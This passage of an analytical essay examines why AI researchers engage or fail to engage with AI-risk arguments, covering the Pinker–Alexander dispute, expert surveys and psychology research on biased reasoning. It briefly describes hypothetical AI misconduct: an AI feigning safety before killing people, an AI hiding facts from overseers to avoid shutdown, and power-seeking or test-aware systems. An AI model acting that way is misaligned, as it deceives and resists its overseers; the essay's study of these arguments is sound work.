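That distinction is sound, and it allows calling an idea "preposterous". But Alexander had complained about what Pinker said of his community, and Pinker replied mostly about what he had said of Alexander himself. The 2023 passage about shared "membership" and a community that had lost its way is about people. So is the line about women in *Enlightenment Now*, if it means that men imagine conquering machines because they are men. Read more charitably, the line is an argument that offers women as proof that intelligence can exist without a drive to conquer. Sharing another person's sneer isn't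 the same as writing it, but a famous professor who shares one with a large audience is still partly responsible for it.

Alexander overstates his case when he accuses Pinker of using "every other dirty attack he can think of". That can't be true, because Pinker wrote several pages on goals, testing and experiment and then debated them with Russell and Aaronson. Wanting to watch an opponent "squirm" is also different from wanting to hear his reasons. Still, Alexander put the arguments before the insults, as C. S. Lewis asked.

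### Pinker's November essay

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on November 23 with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay in *Quillette*. He titled the first part "Really? Really?", turning Alexander's taunt back on him, and opened with a long quotation from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's two endings, a superintelligent AI pretends to be safe, brings about an age of plenty, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

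After years of attacking omniscient machines in general, Pinker now quotes a specific text by a specific opponent, which is a good way to meet the first requirement of engagement. He is less careful with the date. He tells readers that Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, and then that Alexander hasn't given dates but that the forecasters' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now". Anyone reading quickly is likely to conclude that the forecasters expected the world to end in 2027. In the passage Pinker has just quoted, the killing happens in mid-2030. The forecasters' 2027 guess was for when AI would reach the decisive level of ability, and Pinker does mention that their median guesses were later.

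He also calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes with approval. Alexander's range is wide enough to support that description. But being sure that the risk is small is also a mood, and not putting a number on it doesn't make it better founded.

Four days later Pinker was a guest on Michael Shermer's podcast. The program notes for the episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), include the question "Does greater intelligence come with a desire for power?" Most people who worry about AI would answer no. Shapira and the writer Robert Wright had discussed the quarrel that autumn in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, with one segment on whether Pinker owes anyone a debate and another on Pinker and instrumental convergence.

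The second topic, instrumental convergence, is the more useful one to press Pinker on, and he could respond from his own theory of how the mind works. If an intelligent system is a collection of mechanisms, each good at its own kind of problem, it may contain no single agent whose plan would be spoiled by switching it off. That would be a reason to reject instrumental convergence for the machines people are actually building. His opponents would answer that companies now sell AI agents precisely because they can pursue one goal through many steps. Both sides would then finally be disagreeing about the same question, which is whether these machines act as single agents with plans.

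## Whether skeptical AI researchers know the arguments

One commenter on Pinker's exchange with Aaronson wondered whether Pinker had simply never read about instrumental convergence. People who worry about AI often explain AI researchers' doubts the same way, and Yampolskiy's list of skeptics includes a group who have not read the literature. If ignorance is the main cause, skeptics should know less about the argument than concerned researchers do, and many should change their minds when someone explains it.

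### Field's survey

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for both effects. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimated chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Few were safety researchers, and most of those came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also belonged to.

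Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Four terms came from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. The table shows the results for the safety terms. The middle column is the remainder after subtracting the other two from the total.

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or well |
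|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values) | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI do what wiser humans would want) | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Twenty-one percent of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but Field's abstract mistakenly says that only 21 percent "had heard of" it. At least 37 percent had heard of it, and the true share is probably higher, since the other 63 percent includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing more. Even so, most of these researchers could not have explained a term that is central to the argument for AI risk.

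Field then asked how far they agreed with nine statements, most of them common objections to AI safety. The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. People in the second expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

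The people in the "tool" cluster knew less about AI safety. The better someone knew the term "instrumental convergence", the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Field concludes that some skepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises".

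### Why the correlation is weak evidence

Field concludes that unfamiliarity is strongly linked to low concern, but −0.23 is a weak correlation. Squared, it means that knowledge of the term accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Pairing four safety terms with nine statements also gives 36 possible correlations, and about two of them would look statistically significant by chance alone. Some of the other comparisons depend on very few people. For example, 29 percent of those who knew instrumental convergence well thought that future AIs would be mere tools, against 41 percent of the rest. Only about 20 people knew the term that well, so the gap would disappear if two or three of them had answered differently.

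Including safety researchers in the sample is a bigger problem. The group seems to have had seven people, since Field's averages for it are all exact sevenths (1.57, for instance, is 11 divided by 7). They had studied the safety terms for their work, and they rated the statement that risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5, against 3.27 for the academics. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on knowledge of instrumental convergence, the correlation would be around −0.15 even if this knowledge had nothing to do with opinion among everyone else. Much of Field's result could therefore arise because people who work on AI safety both know its vocabulary and worry about AI.

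Their case also illustrates how concern can cause familiarity. People who find the risk plausible have more reason to read about it than people who find it silly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an example from Harvard. Before the event, the median audience member put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar at around 50 percent. The median AI researcher had said 5 percent on a similar question in 2023. The wording was slightly different and AI had improved in the meantime, but the most likely reason for most of the gap is that worried people go to talks about AI risk.

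People can also know an argument without knowing the jargon for it. In Field's sample, 43 percent had little or no familiarity with "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data. Nearly everyone who trains a model does something of the kind. Similarly, only 37 percent knew even a little about the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51 percent agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Some of these people had presumably met the idea under another name or worked it out for themselves.

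Field also cites the 77 percent of respondents who agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, as a sign that skeptics don't really reject the premises. But 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. The two figures add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent, because a person can think a danger deserves some attention and that other people exaggerate it.

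### What happened when people read the case

Field's experiment avoids the problem of who chooses to read about AI by assigning each respondent a short text at random. One was an excerpt from Stuart Russell's essay "Of Myths and Moonshine", which summarizes the worry about misaligned goals. Another came from a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, and a third from "Situational Awareness", in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, a baseline, was a *WIRED* article on preventing the malicious use of AI that doesn't mention human extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements again after reading.

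Their answers moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Readers liked Russell's text best, though it didn't change their minds measurably more than the others did.

If researchers were skeptical only because they hadn't heard the argument, Russell's text should have had a clear effect. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, Field could easily have missed an average shift of half a point on the five-point scale. A short excerpt also leaves out part of the case. The result doesn't show that researchers can't be persuaded, and Field goes too far in suggesting that they may have been defensive.

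Some respondents had reasons for their skepticism. One who had just read about the subject objected to a specific inference, saying that the text extrapolated naively from a graph and that extrapolating Moore's law the same way would eventually give us transistors too small for physics to allow. Another who had also just read about the subject dismissed the text, seeing "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

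### Gates's interviews

Vael Gates gave researchers much longer to hear the argument, interviewing 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. According to Gates's *Interviews*, a website with most of the transcripts, 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, and the other five were recommended. Gates writes in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that presenting arguments about the risks of advanced AI was at the core of the interviews.

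Gates asked interviewees to imagine an AI that runs a company. Its owner tells it to maximize profit without exploiting anybody, but people don't know how to translate such wishes precisely into mathematics. Gates asked what interviewees thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Later in the scenario, the AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it leaves awkward facts out of the memos it sends them. Gates then presented the argument known as instrumental convergence, without naming it, by asking whether interviewees agreed that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and that this too is dangerous.

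At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 interviewees who responded to the argument about intentions called it valid, as did 55 of the 91 who responded to the argument about shutdown. These counts are generous because they include anyone who ever called the argument valid, even people who rejected it at another point, as at least 18 did with the argument about intentions. One person sorted most of the answers, and nobody checked them systematically. Some interviewees may also have agreed out of politeness to the person making the argument.

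Still, the interviews test whether ignorance explains the skepticism better than Field's correlation does, because Gates explained the argument to everyone before asking whether they accepted it. Beforehand, 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Roughly 64 percent of that group accepted the argument about intentions, compared with about 53 percent of those who had never heard of alignment. People who knew the term were also more likely to accept the argument about shutdown. Background knowledge made some difference, but more than a third of those who had heard of alignment, and nearly half of those who hadn't, rejected the argument about intentions after hearing it.

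People most often rejected the shutdown argument because they thought nobody would design an AI's objective to create such incentives, or because humans or other AIs would be watching it. Those who rejected the argument about intentions said that the problem would be solved in the normal course of development, that testing would catch mistakes, or that humans have conflicting aims too. Pinker makes the same argument about testing. Whether or not these replies are good, the people who gave them at least said what they thought was wrong with the argument. Gates's short version gave them little chance to hear the usual answers to their objections, such as the one about systems that know when they are being tested.

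The interviews influenced some of the researchers. Thirty said that AI with the general abilities of a human would never exist, but nine of them also gave a date for its arrival in the same conversation. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 who answered a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 had done something new in their work because of it. A lasting effect didn't necessarily mean agreement, since those who had rejected the argument about intentions were more likely to report one than those who had accepted it.

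Gates found that interviewees who accepted both arguments tended to have more highly cited papers and to work at higher-ranked universities. This might not hold up in another sample, because so many comparisons were possible among 97 people, and it doesn't settle whether the skeptics were weaker or stronger scientists. But it does count against the idea that only people on the fringe of the field take the argument seriously.

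### Russell's argument in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has put the argument to far more people, though with much less explanation. Its surveys quote a passage from the same Russell essay that Field used. Russell says the worry is that machines will become good at making decisions, not that they will become conscious. He supports this with the same two points Gates put to interviewees, the difficulty of specifying human values and instrumental convergence. AI Impacts asks respondents whether the argument points at an important problem.

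In the 2023 survey, 41 percent called the problem Russell describes a "very important problem", according to *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post's writer thinks it "crazy" not to choose the highest answer, "among the most important problems in the field". But the post also includes a remark by the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that a problem's importance comes from having a reasonable way to attack it, not from how much depends on the answer. By that standard, a sensible researcher could accept every step of Russell's argument and still rank the problem below one they know how to work on.

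AI Impacts has run the survey four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round, which is presented in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that nearly all the questions in the first three rounds were identical, which makes comparison easier. The latest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. In that round, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5 to 10 percent, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. The average rose less, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

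The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion, because many people answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from 5 to 10 percent. In the new survey, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey, already put that share between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

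These figures suggest that many AI researchers don't dismiss the risk. Half of those who answered put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety. But it doesn't seem to be their main worry. Portfolio reports that 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, while 46 percent were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. A separate survey asked more than 4,000 researchers for their main concern, and only 3 percent named existential risk. So a researcher who never mentions extinction may know the argument and believe the chance is real, but worry more about other things.

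The AI Impacts numbers are also easy to overinterpret, since only about a tenth of the people invited to the latest round responded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was invited to the 2023 round but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other skeptics refused for the same reason, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it asked about existential risk in four different ways and got similar answers. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from one odd wording, but it doesn't show how the people who refused would have answered. Dietterich's refusal is also hard to attribute to ignorance, since he had read the questions he objected to.

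More recent evidence is thin, but it doesn't suggest that many researchers now rule out a catastrophe. The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, only 7.8 percent thought it not at all plausible that a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

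Ignorance of the arguments explains even less of the skepticism among the field's leaders. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the academics were more skeptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Leading professors at Berkeley or Princeton had probably heard the idea before. The company researchers may know more about unreleased models, or may have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress. The academics may also be following the habits of their field, as the AI researcher David Krueger's cultural explanation of such skepticism would suggest. Another introduction to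 the argument would not remove any of these differences. It's unclear how much would change after a longer exchange, such as the one the Forecasting Research Institute arranged among 22 forecasters and experts.

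## Psychological reasons for avoiding an opposing case

Most of the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence", and many had probably never come across it. Others may have chosen not to look into the subject, looked into it determined to find fault, or decided from what they had heard about its defenders that they could skip it. Psychologists have studied all three habits, mostly with political questions such as the death penalty. None of the experiments described here was about AI, so applying them to AI researchers takes some guesswork.

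### Not looking

Selective exposure means preferring information that agrees with one's views and avoiding information that doesn't. In a typical experiment, researchers ask people for their opinion on an issue, offer them a list of articles, half of which agree with them, and count how many they choose from each side. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies of this kind, with just under 8,000 participants. On average, people preferred information that agreed with them by 0.36 standard deviations (d = 0.36). Given one article on each side, about two people in three will pick the one that agrees with them.

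A bias of this size is unlikely to keep people from seeing the opposing case for long. Someone who has it and chooses ten times between an article they agree with and one they disagree with has less than a 2 percent chance of never picking one they disagree with. What people read also depends on what is available to them. Hart and colleagues mention a 1965 review which concluded that selective exposure looked strong in everyday life because people's surroundings contain mostly information they agree with. An AI researcher whose colleagues all doubt the risk could go years without hearing a good case for it, even without avoiding one. Someone who works at MIRI could miss good objections in the same way.

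The preference varied a good deal with the circumstances. In this table a minus sign means that people preferred the opposing side's information:

| Circumstances | Average d | Groups of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tied to people's lasting values | 0.51 | 120 |
| Issue not tied to them | 0.24 | 180 |
| Closed-minded people | 0.69 | 6 |
| Open-minded people | 0.11 | 6 |
| Low confidence in one's view | 0.45 | 40 |
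| High confidence in one's view | 0.23 | 36 |
| Opposing information more useful for the task | −0.39 | 11 |

People who felt sure of their view avoided the other side less, perhaps because they expected to be able to answer it. So a skeptic who refuses to read about AI risk may be less certain than he sounds, though the difference is too small to show whether any particular skeptic is unsure. The last row seems more important, even though it covers only 11 groups. Some of these participants were preparing for a debate or had to write an essay for the other side, and they sought out their opponents' views. A computer scientist giving a newspaper a quick quote has no such task, and may leave the opposing case unread because he has no use for it, even if he doesn't find it threatening.

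Most of the participants were university students choosing from short lists in a laboratory. *Gaffe Appeal*, a field experiment on election messages, calls the wider evidence that people prefer agreeable information "notably mixed".

Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, tested whether people would accept a smaller possible prize to avoid reading opposing views. They assigned 202 Americans to read eight statements against their own view of same-sex marriage and entered them in a drawing for $10. Participants could switch to eight statements they agreed with if they accepted a $7 prize instead, and 63 percent did. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage switched at similar rates, 64 and 61 percent. A repeat with 245 people gave almost the same result.

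This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because nobody knew the odds of winning and people may have thought switching would cost them only a few cents. As Frimer and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment also had no control condition in which people read something that neither supported nor challenged their beliefs. In a later survey, they found that people also preferred to hear from those who shared their taste in Coke or Pepsi. Hardly anyone feels threatened by a different taste in soda, so part of the effect must be the ordinary pleasure of hearing one's own opinion.

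People did have more specific reasons to avoid opposing political views. In another of their studies, 236 people explained why they did or didn't want to hear someone's views on same-sex marriage. Those who disagreed with the speaker expected that listening would make them angry, take effort, and damage their relationship with the speaker. Familiarity with the opposing arguments doesn't explain the avoidance, because participants in the earlier studies knew less about their opponents' reasons than about their allies'.

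These expectations tend to be too pessimistic. Dorison, Minson and Rogers (2019), in *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts*, ran five studies with 2,455 people. In the first, they recruited more than 200 Clinton voters seconds after Donald Trump finished his 2017 inaugural address, asked how they would feel if they watched it, then had them watch all 17 minutes. According to the researchers' CNN article, *What Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz supporters have in common* (2019), the experience was better than predicted 61 percent of the time, worse 28 percent of the time and as predicted the rest of the time. Democrats who watched Ted Cruz and Republicans who watched Bernie Sanders made the same mistake. They underestimated how much of the speech they would agree with. When the researchers told people about the error, selective exposure fell by 24 to 34 percent.

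Someone who expects writing about AI risk to be about killer robots might be pleasantly surprised by Carlsmith's premises. But the thought of everyone dying is part of what makes the subject unpleasant, and a reader who expects to find that upsetting may be right.

### Looking with a double standard

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more strictly or leniently depending on whether its conclusion is welcome. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 undergraduates, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. One found that the penalty deters murder and the other found that it doesn't. For half the students, the researchers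 switched which method went with which result, so neither conclusion had the better method behind it. Students on each side still found the study that supported their view more convincing, and after reading both, the two groups reported views that were further apart than before.

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) studied how people respond to arguments they disagree with. In their first experiment, 54 students at the University of Michigan read 14 short arguments, one for each side of seven issues, on a computer that timed them. One argument was that states should abolish the death penalty because it risks killing innocent people. The students rated each argument's strength and then wrote down whatever came to mind about its conclusion. Across two experiments, people spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, tried harder to refute them,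 and judged them weaker. Edwards and Smith suggest that readers accept an argument they agree with more or less as it stands, but search their memory for something to undermine one they disagree with.

This is nearly the opposite of refusing to engage. A skeptic who read Stuart Russell's case for concern this way would raise more objections to it than a sympathetic reader would. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed did so. The reader dismisses the case only if they stop at the first objection that comes to mind, such as that we could switch the machine off, and never ask whether anyone has answered it.

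Knowing more doesn't seem to help. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* reports the same pattern of disputing opposing arguments and accepting supporting ones, and the people whose attitudes hardened most included the most politically sophisticated, presumably because they had more counterarguments to draw on. The problem also isn't always an inability to recognize a good argument. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, asked people to judge one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence. In their first experiment, people's beliefs didn't predict how well they could tell sound arguments from unsound ones, but people were more likely to call an argument sound if they already believed its claim.

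### When a double standard is rational

The students in the death-penalty experiment may have been less unreasonable than they look. If a study contradicts something you have good reason to believe, one likely explanation is that the study is flawed. Suppose two readers agree, before seeing a study's result, that it has a 70 percent chance of being sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and a flawed one is as likely to support a claim as to oppose it. The study then supports a claim that one reader thinks 90 percent likely and the other 10 percent. By Bayes' rule, they should now think the following:

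| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is true, before | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the study is sound, after seeing its result | 81% | 32% |
| Chance that the claim is true, after | 98% | 39% |

So the doubter is right to think the study is probably flawed. But he should still move a long way toward its conclusion, because the study might be sound. In this simple case, becoming more doubtful would be a mistake.

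Later research supports the double standard better than the polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four follow-up studies and found substantially unequal ratings. They also found polarization in people's own reports of how their views on capital punishment had changed, but someone who has just read a report they disliked may say it strengthened their convictions when it didn't. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, another follow-up, separates people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who began neutral and took a side. It describes genuine polarization as "real but infrequent".

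Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran a better test by asking people the same questions before and after they read the evidence. One of their three experiments followed the 1979 procedure with nearly 700 people. Each report that the death penalty fails to deter crime lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and each report that it works raised liberals' belief by about 0.3 points. Like the doubter in the table, both groups moved toward evidence they would probably have preferred not to see. Liberals' support for the death penalty itself barely moved, since people can oppose it for other reasons. Across all three experiments, Guess and Coppock found almost no sign that unwelcome information backfired.

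However, prior belief can't excuse every double standard. Wanting a different outcome is no reason to doubt a report, yet Dolan's (2017) *Trump and Clinton supporters accept new information* describes research in which people were less likely to accept new information when it conflicted with the political outcome they wanted. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment in which researchers wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument on each topic, using essentially the same sentences and changing only their order and the conclusion. Each side rated its own version higher. Distrust of the evidence can't explain this, because both versions contained the same evidence.

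Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction may reasonably suspect that an argument to the contrary has a false premise. But they would be wrong to count the argument's failure as further evidence that extinction is unlikely, because that belief was their only reason for thinking the argument failed.

### Misjudging the people who disagree

Lee Ross, one of the three researchers behind the 1979 experiment, later developed an account of why people think poorly of their opponents. He used the term "naive realism" for the conviction that one sees the world as it is. People with this conviction expect any reasonable person who knows the facts to agree with them, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees must be uninformed, irrational or biased.

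In the dispute about AI, each side often calls the other ignorant, confused or paid to think as it does. Any of these may be true of a particular person, but it is Bulverism to offer one as an explanation before showing that the person is wrong.

Minson and Dorison reviewed three theories of why people dislike hearing the other side: contradiction threatens their self-image, listening takes effort, and naive realism makes the other side seem wrong from the start. They found the strongest evidence for naive realism but called for more systematic research. If they are right, people may avoid an argument more because they expect to be wearied by nonsense than because they fear losing. That would fit how Marcus Hutchins turned down Shapira's invitation, and it would explain why the Clinton voters underestimated how much of Trump's speech they would agree with.

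Naive realism also makes it hard for people to see their own biases. In 2002 Ross, Emily Pronin and Daniel Lin reported several studies of what they called the bias blind spot. People rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates, or fellow travelers at an airport. In another study, Stanford students compared themselves with their peers on a list of personal qualities, and most rated themselves above average. The researchers then explained that people tend to overrate themselves and asked the students about their own ratings. Of those who had rated themselves above average, nearly two-thirds still said their ratings were accurate, and some of the others said they had been too modest.

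Reading about bias is a poor defense against it. Many people in the rationalist community, where much of the case for AI risk developed, have read a lot about cognitive biases. That may help them catch some of their own mistakes, but it also teaches them many terms they can use to label other people's mistakes.

### What Turing and Bengio reported

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report, Alan Turing listed five reasons people gave for thinking intelligent machines impossible. He considered two of them purely emotional: an unwillingness to admit that humanity could have intellectual rivals, and a religious feeling that it would be irreverent to build such machines. He thought intellectuals were as prone to the first as anybody, since "they have more to lose". He saw little point in refuting either, though he expected that producing the machines would have some effect.

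In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't exist. Turing said this objection didn't need refuting. He recommended consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

Turing was writing about whether machines could think, and his only evidence was his impression of the people around him. His diagnosis could explain why someone denies that people will build very capable AI, but it is less useful for explaining why a critic accepts that and denies that the AI would seek power. To his credit, he didn't rely on psychology to win the dispute, and he answered the other objections, including one based on Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic, with arguments. He also wrote that the wish behind the "heads in the sand" objection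 "affects most of us who think about it at all", which seems to include him.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, described his own resistance to thinking about AI risk in an August 2023 blog post. He wrote that for most of his career he hadn't considered how people might misuse his research, because the results seemed so far from human abilities and the work was purely academic. He now thought this had been short-sighted, and that he had also paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of AI. He said it is emotionally hard for researchers to accept that work they believe in could be dangerous. He had once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but after ChatGPT he was 90 percent confident that it would take between five and twenty years.

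Bengio already knew the argument by 2019, when he asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point about instrumental convergence in a Facebook discussion. Together, that exchange and his account are good evidence that a leading researcher can understand the case for concern and do little about it for years. Explaining the argument to him again in 2020 would probably not have changed much.

Bengio's account is weaker evidence of what held him back, because people often don't know the reasons for their own opinions and choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Bengio also gives an ordinary reason for his earlier view in his post, that he thought the danger was very far off. When the evidence changed, so did his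 forecast and his level of concern. Pride in his work may have made the distant forecast more comfortable, but he might have held it anyway. When he answered the main objections to AI safety in July 2024, he began by answering the claim that human-level AI is impossible or centuries away.

People who change their minds are also an unrepresentative sample, because a researcher who reconsidered the argument and still found it weak has no change of mind to write about. Those who did change their minds may judge their former selves too harshly, since it is tempting to attribute an old opinion to bias and a new one to evidence. Zack Korman, who used to worry about AI, could explain his opposite change of mind the same way.

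### What would show bias on one side only

All three habits probably affect people who worry about AI as much as people who don't. The audience at the Harvard event suggests that worried people seek out discussion of the risk, much as skeptics avoid it. Yampolskiy, who warns about AI risk, declined to describe some of Cegłowski's skeptical arguments because of their names, and he would probably object if a skeptic treated his own arguments that way.

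Commitment may even make people worried about AI more prone to selective exposure. In studies that compared levels of commitment, Hart and colleagues found that highly committed people preferred information that agreed with their views by 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for people with little commitment. They mention sacrificing something for a view as one source of commitment. A researcher who gives up a job to warn about AI may therefore find it harder to read a good objection. A skeptic who has spent thirty years building AI is also committed, and has a reputation among colleagues to protect.

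Researchers have looked hardest for a difference between the sides in American politics, and they have found little. Frimer and colleagues pooled their studies and found that liberals and conservatives were about equally motivated to avoid each other's views, with an effect size (d) of roughly 0.6 for each. Ditto, Liu and Clark (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, examined each side's claim that the other is the biased one and concluded that both are biased.

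But the AI dispute could be different, because it is much more comforting to conclude that AI is safe than that it is dangerous. *When freedom of choice leads to bias*, a study of how people look up health information, found that participants facing a threat to their health preferred reassuring material. This preference may even have outweighed their wish to defend an existing opinion, though the study describes its conclusions as tentative. If people react to AI in the same way, the wish for reassurance would mainly favor skepticism. However, someone whose career and friendships depend on AI being dangerous may not be reassured to hear that it isn't.

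An experiment could settle some of this. Researchers could write pairs of arguments about AI in nearly the same sentences, one ending in alarm and the other in reassurance, then see whether skeptics favor their own side's version by a wider margin than concerned people do. They could also time both groups as they read, or charge both a small price to avoid the other side's best essay. Caplan's ideological Turing test would measure how well each side can state the other's case. If skeptics did worse on all of these, researchers could fairly conclude that bias explains more of the skepticism than of the concern. But they can't tell which side's bias leads it into error without knowing the truth. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* could do this for American politics because it used news items that could be checked for accuracy. It found that liberals were better than conservatives at telling true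 from false. Nobody can check whether AI will destroy humanity, but people on both sides have predicted what AI would be able to do and by when, and many of those dates have passed. Scott Alexander made a start by collecting Pinker's comments on what language models couldn't do, but he is Pinker's opponent and he chose the examples. A fair test would need every dated prediction from many people on both sides, gathered by someone who didn't know in advance which ones had come true.

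## How academic fields and rival groups discourage engagement

A group can leave an argument unanswered even when none of its members is especially prone to selective exposure or motivated reasoning. What researchers read depends on what their colleagues discuss, publish and reward, and they trust one another to have checked most of the claims they haven't checked themselves. This usually saves a lot of time, but it can also leave a whole field confident that an argument fails when hardly anyone in the field has examined it.

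### Boundary work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn described how scientists publicly credit science with certain qualities in order to place some other activity outside it, which he called boundary work (*Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, 1983). They tend to do this when they want authority over another profession's subject, want to exclude rivals who also claim to be scientists, or want to keep outsiders from controlling their research.

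Scientists emphasize different qualities of science depending on the rival. John Tyndall, who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain, competed with both the Church and the engineers. He described science as empirical and useful when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against the engineers, whose inventions many people thought owed nothing to scientists. Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of bad faith, since science is all of these things.

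Gieryn's example of excluding a rival is phrenology, the theory that the bumps on a person's skull reveal their character. George Combe was its leading defender in Edinburgh in the early 1800s. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged him to name one practical anatomist who would "stake his reputation" on it. Combe replied that the anatomists couldn't judge fairly because most had already expressed contempt for phrenology, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. He never got the chair of logic he wanted at the university, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section.

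Hamilton also tested phrenology. Combe held that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women, but Hamilton's experiments suggested otherwise. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton engaged with the theory in his experiments, but not in his challenge about reputations. If endorsing a theory would ruin an anatomist, anatomists' unwillingness to endorse it is weak evidence that it is false.

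But phrenology was false, even though Combe compared himself to Galileo and Newton, whose discoveries the experts of their day had also rejected. So when a field dismisses an idea as unscientific without answering it, that doesn't show that the idea has merit.

### A field that stopped asking

In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment piece for *New Scientist*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes his own field in terms that fit Gieryn's description well. He writes that by 2012, after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and worked instead on specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field began to worry about that question, he says, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers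 often didn't know the arguments either.

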